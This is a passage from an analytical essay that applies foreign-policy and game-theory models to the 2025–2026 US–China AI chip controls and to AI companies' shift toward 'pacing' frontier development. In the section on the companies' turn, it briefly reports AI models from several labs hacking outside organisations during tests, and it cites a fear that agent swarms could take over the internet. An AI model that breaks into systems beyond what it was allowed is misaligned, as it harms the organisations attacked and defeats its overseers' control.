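Soviet conduct in Cuba is hard to explain without organisational routines. Soviet leaders wanted to keep their missiles secret until they were ready, but the crews laid out the launch sites as they did at home and left them without camouflage, and American analysts recognised the sites in aerial photographs. In Washington, the military chiefs pressed President Kennedy to bomb the sites, while Robert McNamara argued for a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade, partly because the air force could not promise that bombing would destroy every missile. Kennedy and his advisers all wanted the missiles out of Cuba, so a forecaster could not have predicted which option would win from that shared interest alone.

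Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents pick their officials and can overrule them. If he is right, a forecaster can usually study the president's goals and ignore the departments, except on matters the president pays little attention to.

Robert Putnam added the foreign rival in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). In his two-level game, a leader negotiates with another country and also needs groups at home to accept the result. The leader's "win-set" is Putnam's term for the deals those groups would accept. Suppose two leaders are negotiating how many American chips China may buy each month. American groups would accept up to 50,000 and Chinese groups would accept 30,000 or more, so the leaders can settle between 30,000 and 50,000. If Congress will accept at most 35,000, the range shrinks to between 30,000 and 35,000, which helps the American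 president hold out for a low number. If Congress will accept at most 25,000, no deal is possible.

A leader may also make a sincere promise and then break it because others at home block it. Putnam called this involuntary defection. A rival that mistakes it for cheating may punish the leader who was trying to keep the deal.

### The cost of adding factions

Rational-actor theorists can reasonably reply to Allison and Putnam that factions have interests too, so a forecaster can treat each one as a player. But this takes many more inputs. A game between two countries with two moves each needs eight payoffs. If each country has three factions and each faction has two moves, there are six players and 64 possible outcomes, so the forecaster needs 384 payoffs. Many of them won't matter, but someone has to work out which. The forecaster must also know which factions have the authority to decide.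 The stakeholder method needs only three or four numbers per faction, but those numbers are experts' guesses.

A forecaster can't always avoid this problem by treating the factions as one player with average interests. Suppose Beijing is choosing whether to ban American chips, ration them or admit them freely, and three invented groups rank the options as follows.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
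|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Ban | Ration | Admit freely |
| Economic planners | Ration | Admit freely | Ban |
| Small AI developers | Admit freely | Ban | Ration |

The small developers prefer a ban to rationing because they expect their larger competitors to get the rations. Two of the three groups prefer a ban to rationing, two prefer rationing to free imports, and two prefer free imports to a ban. Under majority rule, each policy loses to one of the others, so the outcome depends on which options are considered first. Although each group is rational, no single ranking describes the government they make up. China's leaders don't hold votes among industries, but the same cycle could arise under any leadership that lets different coalitions prevail at different times.

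### Computing power or self-reliance

Two simple accounts of what Beijing wants lead to different forecasts. If it wants as much computing power as possible for Chinese AI developers, it should buy American chips whenever Washington allows the sale. If it wants to end China's dependence on American chips as soon as possible, it should refuse them so that developers have to buy Chinese ones. The accounts are harder to tell apart when Washington tightens export controls, because both then predict heavy investment in Chinese chips.

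The controls began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration tightened them in each of the following years. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how China responded in May 2024 with a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented American chips in foreign data centres and bought smuggled ones. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from renting and another fifth from smuggling. Both are consistent with a desire for computing power, but they are better evidence of the companies' aims than of Beijing's.

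In December 2024 the Biden administration widened the controls again, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither account clearly predicted the ban, which brought China no computing power or chip factories, though Beijing may have hoped it would deter further controls. China added restrictions on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump's global tariffs, and broadened them in October, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce later that month, and in November China suspended the measures for a year.

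In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it lifted the ban. Chinese officials then urged Chinese companies not to buy the chip, although a government that wanted computing power would have let them resume buying. In September the country's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Yu, in *China ban on Nvidia chips is not just about a trade spat*, thinks Alibaba and Tencent would probably have kept buying if the regulators had not intervened.

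In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. A rule issued on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). It limited shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers, and the United States charged a 25 percent tariff. Also in January, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chip, according to Jordamøn. Semafor reported that China banned imports of some Nvidia chips in May, the month Trump visited Beijing.

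Beijing did let some H200s in. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by November 2026, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and if each received about 10,000 chips, Beijing had let in about one in seven.

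The latest American move, on 16 November 2026, was a rule requiring foreign data centres to get a licence if they use advanced American chips to give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). To stop companies re-exporting chips to China, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

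| American move | Forecast if Beijing wants computing power | Forecast if Beijing wants self-reliance | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of 2022 to mid-2024 | Fund Chinese chips; tolerate renting and smuggling | Fund Chinese chips | Government funded Chinese chips; companies rented and smuggled |
| Wider controls, December 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Banned some mineral exports |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Seek a reversal | Accept it | Hard to separate from the response to tariffs |
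| H20 ban lifted, July 2025 | Buy | Refuse | Discouraged buying |
| H200 approved, December 2025 | Buy | Refuse | Blocked most; admitted some |
| Limits on renting and re-export, November 2026 | Seek a reversal; admit H200s | Object little; keep H200s out | Objected strongly; kept most H200s out; kept minerals flowing |

Assuming that Beijing wants self-reliance gives the better forecast both times Washington loosened its controls. Predicting that Beijing would refuse the H20 would have been impressive, because Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia chips for years and a forecast of no change would have been wrong. By the time Washington approved the H200, anyone assuming no change would also have predicted refusal. The H200 was still a somewhat harder test, since it was more powerful and Beijing had a stronger reason to accept it.

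### Who wanted what in Washington

Within 20 months, the United States banned a chip, lifted the ban, approved a better chip and then restricted chip rentals. Competition between groups within the country explains this sequence more easily than a single national interest in staying ahead of China.

Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that sales would make China dependent on American technology, while bans would push Chinese rivals to innovate. Amodei, whose company buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wrote in January 2026 that selling was a mistake because it would help China's chip industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports both arguments. Each man's forecast of China's response implied that the policy that suited his company also served the national interest.

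Officials were just as divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chip smuggling. But he told CNBC that "Commerce has the pen", according to The Times of Israel's *US Treasury chief blames Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that Trump approved curbs on chip sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled.

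Huang resigned on 12 November over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. The rule on rented chips came out four days later. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but the BIS (2026) press release attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments seldom admit publicly that another department wrote their rules. Huang's departure may have weakened opposition to the rule, but it can't fully explain the rule's release. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule long-awaited, so officials had probably been working on it for some time.

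If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, this case counts against Krasner, because an official held up what the president had approved. But Trump may not have minded the delay. On the day the rule came out, he told reporters that it was unwise to insult China just before arriving there, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He also lobbied for Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated on 23 November, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). If Trump approved the curbs in private but regretted their timing in public, he is hard to model even as a single player.

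Congress could soon matter more. On 3 December, senators from both parties accused Jensen Huang or Nvidia of endangering national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Gregory Meeks, their senior member on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans further public hearings. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set for a deal on chips, meaning the range of terms that could win approval at home, is shrinking.

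### Who wanted what in China

The November rule hurt some Chinese companies and helped others. The next day, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 percent, while shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Investors expected developers to turn to Chinese chips. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

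AI developers differ too much for a forecaster to treat them as one group. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other businesses and are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money, so the Hindustan Times considers their outlook much worse. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, so a shortage of American chips hurts it as a developer but may help it as a chip designer. A forecaster who assigned each company a single interest would have to guess which of Alibaba's interests would prevail.

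There is less evidence about the ministries. The Commerce Ministry runs the mineral controls and negotiates with Washington, the internet regulator told companies to stop buying, and customs officers held back the H200s. Outsiders can see these orders but not the arguments that produced them. The different orders could mean that the ministries disagree, or only that Beijing has divided the work among them.

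Two positions on American chips do look like a sign of disagreement within the Chinese government. On 17 November the Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" that Chinese companies were losing access to American chips abroad, while Beijing was keeping hundreds of thousands of American chips out of the mainland. If the government cared only about computing power, it would have admitted those chips, and it would have had little reason to complain if it cared only about self-reliance.

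Factions could explain this if developers won the right to train models abroad while chipmakers won protection at home. But a unitary government could have chosen the same policy, because training abroad gives China computing power without taking domestic sales from Huawei. Jordamøn reports that Beijing told companies to restrict Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations, which sounds like a deliberate policy of this kind. Alternatively, the protest may have been a bargaining move that required no sacrifice. The events of November fit all three explanations.

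### After Shenzhen

Before the November rule, the truce rested partly on an unwritten exchange in which, according to The Business Times, Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. China's suspension of its mineral ban was due to expire on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

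On 24 November, five days after the summit, China's Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the ban on mineral exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ban on exports to American military users stayed in force. The next day, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 percent on China. Beijing called for dialogue and reserved the right to respond. Global Times (2026) reported that on 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the United States would tighten chip controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. As of 3 December, Beijing was known to have responded to the rule on rented chips only with protests and threats.

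This outcome fits poorly with any model in which players answer defection with defection. When Washington widened its controls in December 2024, Beijing cut off mineral exports. A forecaster who based a reaction function on that precedent would have expected the same response again, as would one who assumed that both sides were playing the grim trigger strategy from Abraham and colleagues' repeated game.

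Beijing may have seen no point in punishing Trump for a rule that his officials had pushed through. This explanation draws on Putnam's idea of involuntary defection and is close to the one Garcia Herrero gave at the time of the summit. Another possibility is that Beijing saved its threat for the negotiations over what follows the tariff deal. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the extension runs for only two months and ends at about the same time as the deal. If Beijing was waiting for those negotiations, a unitary actor that looks ahead would have done the same, and the bureaucratic quarrels in Washington had little to do with Beijing's response.

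### Forecasts made beforehand

Few people published forecasts of these responses that can be scored. Huang came close in 2025, when he argued that China would become dependent on American technology if Washington allowed sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a similar forecast in January 2026, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Both forecasts depended on China buying the chips, which it mostly refused to do.

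The evidence better supports the other half of Huang's argument, that bans push China to build its own chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to a fifth, according to a Chinese broker's figures cited by the Hindustan Times. But China was funding its chip industry before the controls, and nobody knows how fast Huawei would have grown without them. Beijing also refused the H200 when it was available, which suggests that, at least by then, it would have supported Huawei even without the bans.

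Yu wrote in October 2025, before Trump approved the H200, that China was willing to lose ground in AI for a while in order to build its own chips. Yu inferred this from Beijing's earlier refusals, but the argument implied that Beijing would turn down a better chip too, which it mostly did. Yu also suggested that blocking Nvidia could delay advanced AI features on Chinese platforms by 18 to 24 months. That forecast looks too pessimistic so far. Chinese models had for some time been only about six months behind American ones, according to the Hindustan Times, though that gap is between models, not the features that companies build from them. Smuggled and rented chips also reduced the effect of Beijing's own restrictions.

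Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong made the clearest forecast about the November rule, saying just before the summit that China was likely to respond with targeted measures rather than abandon the truce. If "likely" means 75 percent, he scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06 on the survival of the truce, counting the mineral extension as survival. No targeted measures had appeared by 3 December. If none ever does, he scores 0.56 on the targeted measures, compared with 0.25 for someone who guessed 50 percent. He set no deadline, so he could still be right.

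Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, wrote that if Beijing treated the rule as a new restriction, this "could" make any understanding at the summit harder to sustain. Beijing did treat it that way, and the understanding on minerals lasted at least another two months, but the forecast isn't wrong because "could" allows either outcome. Garcia Herrero argued that Beijing should hold off on reimposing controls on rare earths, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Beijing's choice on minerals was consistent with this advice, but Garcia Herrero was arguing about what would serve China and gave no probability that China would do it.

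None of these people used a formal model, so their record is little evidence of how well one would have done. It does show how easily someone could later claim that the vague forecasts were right.

### Choosing the payoff afterwards

Jordamøn claimed in May 2026 that each round of American restrictions made China's refusal of American chips more predictable. This is sensible, because Chinese planners could not rely on chips that Washington might ban again. But the explanation came four months after the customs officers received their instructions, and the American officials who had approved the sales evidently did not find the refusal predictable. By May, Lutnick had confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. But in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family. Someone who had concluded from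 the events up to May that Beijing cared only about self-reliance would not have expected it to start letting some of these chips in.

An analyst who can change a rival's assumed payoffs after each move can make the model fit any behavior. Suppose Beijing either accepts or refuses American chips on five occasions, which gives 32 possible sequences of responses. If the analyst assumes from the start that Beijing wants self-reliance, the model fits only one of them, five refusals. If the analyst can say after each acceptance that Beijing wanted computing power and after each refusal that it wanted self-reliance, the model fits all 32, so fitting the first five responses doesn't help predict the sixth.

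Assuming that Beijing wants both computing power and sales for Chinese chipmakers is more realistic, but it makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose Beijing admits a share *a* of the H200s on offer. The computing power is worth 10√*a* to it, with each added chip worth less because the first ones go to the most valuable uses, and the harm from lost sales by Chinese chipmakers is 13*a*. The best share is then (5/13)², or about 15 percent, which is close to the one chip in seven that Beijing may have admitted. The match isn't evidence for the model, because 13 was chosen to produce it. The same model could explain admitting every chip if the 13 were 5, or one in a hundred if it were 50.

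Models with factions are even easier to fit to events after the fact, because an analyst can adjust each group's influence as well as its payoffs. The analyst can infer that the chipmakers won if Beijing refuses chips, or that the developers did if it admits them. In the United States, at least, outsiders had some evidence of who was winning before the rule came out, since Bessent had complained in public about Lutnick and Huang had resigned. Beijing began bracing for tougher curbs after Huang's downfall, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Chinese officials seem to have forecast American policy from which faction was winning, and the new rule confirmed their forecast within days.

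The fitted payoff becomes useful if the analyst keeps it and uses it to predict something that hasn't happened yet. The November rule makes rented computing power scarcer, so each H200 should now be worth more to Beijing. If the 10 in the formula rises to 13 and the cost stays at 13, the best share rises from 15 to 25 percent. The formula then predicts that Beijing will let in roughly 70,000 more of the chips waiting in Hong Kong, while a model in which Beijing pursues only self-reliance predicts that it will let in none.

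If policy is a bargain between chipmakers and developers, imports should also rise, because developers who can no longer rent chips abroad will push harder for chips at home. A forecaster could distinguish this from a unitary government with mixed aims by watching who receives the chips. A government trying to get the most AI progress from each chip might send some to small, capable developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A government trying to placate powerful companies would favour Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several of the biggest internet companies got the early chips, but this is weak evidence of their influence, because Washington had approved only ten buyers.

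Data centres that were already renting chips to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so the deadline, 17 February 2027, is a natural date for the test. A forecaster who thinks Beijing wants self-reliance above all could publish a low probability now, say 10 percent, that Beijing will have let in another 50,000 H200s by then.

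## Interests and beliefs that change during the race

An analyst who fixes a rival's payoffs in advance assumes that the rival's goals won't change. In January 2026 Dario Amodei argued that democracies must move fast on AI, though carefully, to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down. A rival that reverses course like this may have the same aims but a new belief about the danger. It may also have new leaders with different aims, or its existing leaders' aims may have changed. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these has happened, but the difference matters to a forecaster because a rational-actor model handles some of these changes much better than others.

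Changes in belief are the easiest to model. In the invented game between the United States and China, a player prefers to match a rival's restraint once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 20 percent. Suppose a company with the same payoffs thinks in January that there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI agents are hard to control. If they are, racing has a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster, and if they aren't, 4 percent. The company estimates the overall risk at about 11 percent, so it races. It also thinks a serious incident this year is 60 percent likely if agents are hard to control and 15 percent likely if they aren't. When an incident happens, the company uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability that agents are hard to control to 50 percent, which raises its estimate of the risk of disaster to 22 percent. It will now slow down if it expects its rivals to do so, although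 its interests haven't changed.

A forecaster who knew all these numbers in January could have predicted how the company would react to an incident. But the incident had only a 24 percent chance of happening, so the forecaster should have given the company's change of mind the same probability. No one can predict which way a rational player's beliefs will move on average, because a company that expected to be more worried by September would already be more worried.

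When a new decision-maker takes over, the model needs new payoffs, which is manageable if the forecaster can list the likely successors. Suppose the present leader would match a slowdown with 80 percent probability and a possible successor with 10 percent. If the successor has a 30 percent chance of taking over before the decision is made, the forecast probability of a match is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59 percent.

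Changes in interests are harder to model than changes in beliefs, because Bayes' rule updates a player's probabilities but not its payoffs. A modeller can specify several sets of payoffs and the probability of moving from one to another, but then needs a theory of why interests change, which rational choice theory doesn't supply.

### Interests formed by the contest

In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), the American political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that states' interests can change as they interact. As a constructivist, he thinks these interests depend on shared ideas about who the states are and how they relate to each other. In his account, the lack of a world government to protect them does not by itself make two states enemies when they first meet. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and each learns from the exchange what to expect of the other.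 After enough hostile exchanges, each defines its own security as protection from the other. Wendt later pointed out that five North Korean nuclear weapons worry the United States more than 500 British ones do. If he is right, the payoffs in each round of a race depend partly on how the players acted in earlier rounds.

Wendt's main example of interests changing for the better is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. Soviet leaders had long believed that capitalist states were bound to be hostile. Gorbachev's government questioned this belief and then made one-sided concessions, so Western governments found it harder to keep treating the Soviet Union as an enemy.

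Rationalists reply that most apparent changes of interest are changes of belief or strategy. In 1994, Robert Powell distinguished a state's preferences over outcomes from its preferences over actions. A government that wants missiles one year and a treaty the next may have wanted security both times. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline had made the Cold War too expensive for Moscow, which would explain Gorbachev's concessions without a change in Soviet interests. Gorbachev was also a new decision-maker, so Wendt's example fits all three kinds of change.

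The rationalist reply, that the rival's beliefs changed rather than its aims, is convincing for changes that take only a few months, since basic aims seldom change that fast. But an analyst can explain any reversal afterwards by attributing a suitable belief or payoff to the rival, so analysts should say beforehand what evidence would change the rival's mind.

### The companies turn towards pacing

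At the start of 2026 Anthropic looked like a company in a prisoner's dilemma. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to race because others would go ahead regardless. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. By June it had made an offer that fits a coordination game instead. It pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches.

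The security incidents came next, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them by date. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test, and in September Google made a similar disclosure about Gemini.

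Many people in the industry wanted to slow down before their chief executives said so. AI company employees put out an open letter in July, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh note. By 19 August, Siegler had compared AI development to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026), although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

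Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and wrote on 15 September that every lab already had the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

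| Company | Its leader's position | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slow the pace without a full pause | Let in outside evaluators; delayed training its next model by at least six weeks; released new models in September and November |
| OpenAI | Pace the frontier; limit how far superintelligence exceeds people | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra; later announced more powerful models |
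| Meta | No agreement to slow down is needed | Delayed Muse by several months for safety testing; reached the frontier by mid-October |

Musk and Hassabis are harder to classify. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, while Musk and Hassabis only voiced support. Hassabis had already proposed in July that an industry body test frontier models, so his support was less of a change.

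### Why they turned, and whether anyone could have known

The chief executives were the same in September as in January, so new decision-makers can't explain much of the change. Amodei attributed it mostly to new beliefs. In the September essay, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He had also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In November, he added that Anthropic's theory of how to do good "remains the same today".

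Amodei also thinks extra time has become more useful. He believes a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Suppose a company counts a disaster as a loss of 200 and a year's delay as a loss of 5. If a year of safety research cuts the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, the delay prevents an expected loss of only 1. If better models to study raise the reduction to 4 percentage points, the delay prevents an expected loss of 8, and the company should now wait even though its interests haven't changed. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the work that the extra time would allow.

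Commercial strategy could also explain the turn toward pacing, even if the companies' interests didn't change. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere but thinks extra time would also benefit the leading companies strategically. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

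If pacing mainly protects the leaders, they should favour it and the laggards should refuse, as the laggard does for some parameter values in Roussel and colleagues' model. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier in September and that others would struggle to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing, while Meta, which was behind, rejected it. Musk and Hassabis don't fit this pattern, since they expressed support although their companies were behind, but they gave up little by doing so. The pattern suggests that a company's position in the race affects its stance, but five companies are too few to separate that effect from the beliefs of the people in charge.

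A rational-actor model built in January from the companies' record would probably have predicted racing throughout the year. That prediction would have seemed right in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge, and wrong from June onwards. A better model would have included the chance of a frightening incident and predicted what each company would do after one. But the forecaster would have had to know how much evidence each chief executive needed, and Zuckerberg's response shows how hard that is. Even after his company's model had attacked a real business, he concluded that legal liability and customers' demand for trustworthy AI would make companies careful enough.

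Zuckerberg's view of foreign competition had also stayed the same. According to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he wrote in early August that a policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the US lead. A forecaster could have used that statement to predict his refusal in September. But statements from January would have been a poor guide to Amodei, and nobody could have known at that point which man would be more predictable.

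One party's refusal to comply does not always end restraint by others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader facing enough danger slows for a while even if its rival never does. Anthropic also announced its training delay seven weeks after Meta caught up in October, although a longer delay would be a much harder test. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, therefore goes too far in arguing from game theory that coordination fails if one party refuses to comply.

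### Statements or conduct

Forecasters also have to decide whether to treat a company's statements or its conduct as its response, because the two often conflict. In February 2026 Anthropic moved towards racing by giving up its promise to pause, but from that month until June it showed restraint by holding back a model called Mythos. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later wrote that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

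By autumn the mismatch had reversed. On 5 November the testing organisation METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because Amodei published his September essay while METR was still doing its assessment, which left little time for any change of policy to show. AI also gave its developers less help a year earlier, so to measure restraint METR would have to estimate how fast Anthropic would have gone without restraint.

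The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is better evidence, but outsiders can't fully check it. The company moved the pretraining of its next model, the long initial stage of training, from November to January. It said no particular incident caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which will make up some of the lost time.

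The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The delay was therefore already public, but the filing also makes it more credible, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties. Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, though the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

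The promise to admit evaluators has the same problem. Anthropic's evaluators have started work, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. A forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would "admit evaluators" in 2026 has come true, but probably not if it specified "employee-like access".

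NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training in September at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI announced more powerful models in the following months, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*. Such a pause counts as a slowdown in training, but perhaps not when judged by how capable OpenAI's models were by December.

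Altman's words also show how little statements can reveal about interests. He now wants limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and wrote that this was "not a natural position for me". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Altman may have come to care more about human control, or he may always have cared and only now believe that it is at risk, and what he wrote is consistent with both explanations.

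Conduct is better to score when a company gives up something outsiders can observe. Halting a planned product is easier to observe than moving an unpublished training date. By this measure, Meta also showed restraint, because Zuckerberg says it delayed Muse by several months, longer than Anthropic's six weeks. But a company can keep training new models while it delays a launch, so a forecaster who wants to know whether capabilities will advance more slowly should ask about training separately.

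### What China's leaders are after

People disagree about China's interests even though they have not visibly changed. Many Americans assume that China is racing to build AGI first. Others think it mainly wants to get existing AI into factories, hospitals and offices as quickly as possible.

Chinese government policy in 2025 focused mostly on wide use of AI. Xi told the Politburo in April that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, released in August, aimed for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, targets that do not require China to have the world's most capable model.

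Some Chinese companies have AGI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with that aim, and Xi invited him to a meeting of leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan to computing infrastructure over three years when its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal that September. His statement is good evidence of what Alibaba wants investors and engineers to believe, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese state wants.

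The evidence from 2026 also suggests that the Chinese government, at least, is aiming for wide use of AI rather than AGI. A leadership that expected AGI soon and wanted it first would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. Chan's reading that Chinese policymakers consider runaway AI progress a distant prospect also supports this view. But Beijing could still be preparing for a long race to AGI, in which Chinese chip factories would be worth more than a few months of imported computing power. Data centres and better models serve both aims, so spending on them doesn't show which one Beijing is pursuing.

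The dispute matters because a government that mainly wants widespread use of AI should value adopting another country's AGI almost as much as building its own. In the RAND game, that payoff makes it more willing to match restraint, but only if it expects to have access to the foreign technology. American export controls make that access less certain, so they could push a government to build its own AGI even if it has no great wish to be first. Wendt would probably say that hostile interaction was forming a new interest, while a rationalist would say that China always wanted secure access to AI and has learned that it can't depend on the United States for it.

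Chinese behavior after an American slowdown might not reveal which account is right. Chinese developers might slow down regardless of what Beijing wanted, because they would have less to copy. As ChinaTalk points out, if following American models gains them about six months of progress and American companies hold back each new model for six months, the gap may stay much the same. Conversely, if China kept putting AI into factories during an American pause, it would not be breaking any implicit bargain about AGI, although people in Washington might well say it was.

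### Whether race talk causes racing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Such talk encourages governments to put speed before safety and to see other countries as opponents, which makes cooperation harder. It may also persuade a rival to start racing. They suggested that governments and researchers describe AI as a shared project for the common good.

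The coordination version of the RAND game, with a shared cost of 20, shows how this could happen. A country should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent confident that its rival will too. If speeches about winning cut that confidence from 85 to 75 percent, the country accelerates. Its rival sees this and accelerates too, which gives both countries evidence that the speeches were right.

Race talk could also change what leaders want. In the same game, accelerating against a restrained rival brings an expected gain of 16, less than the shared loss. If leaders come to value winning for its own sake and add 25 to the value of being first, the gain rises to 21, which exceeds that loss. Racing is then the dominant strategy, and better communication alone will no longer help. This version of the argument is closest to Wendt's because the contest has created a new interest.

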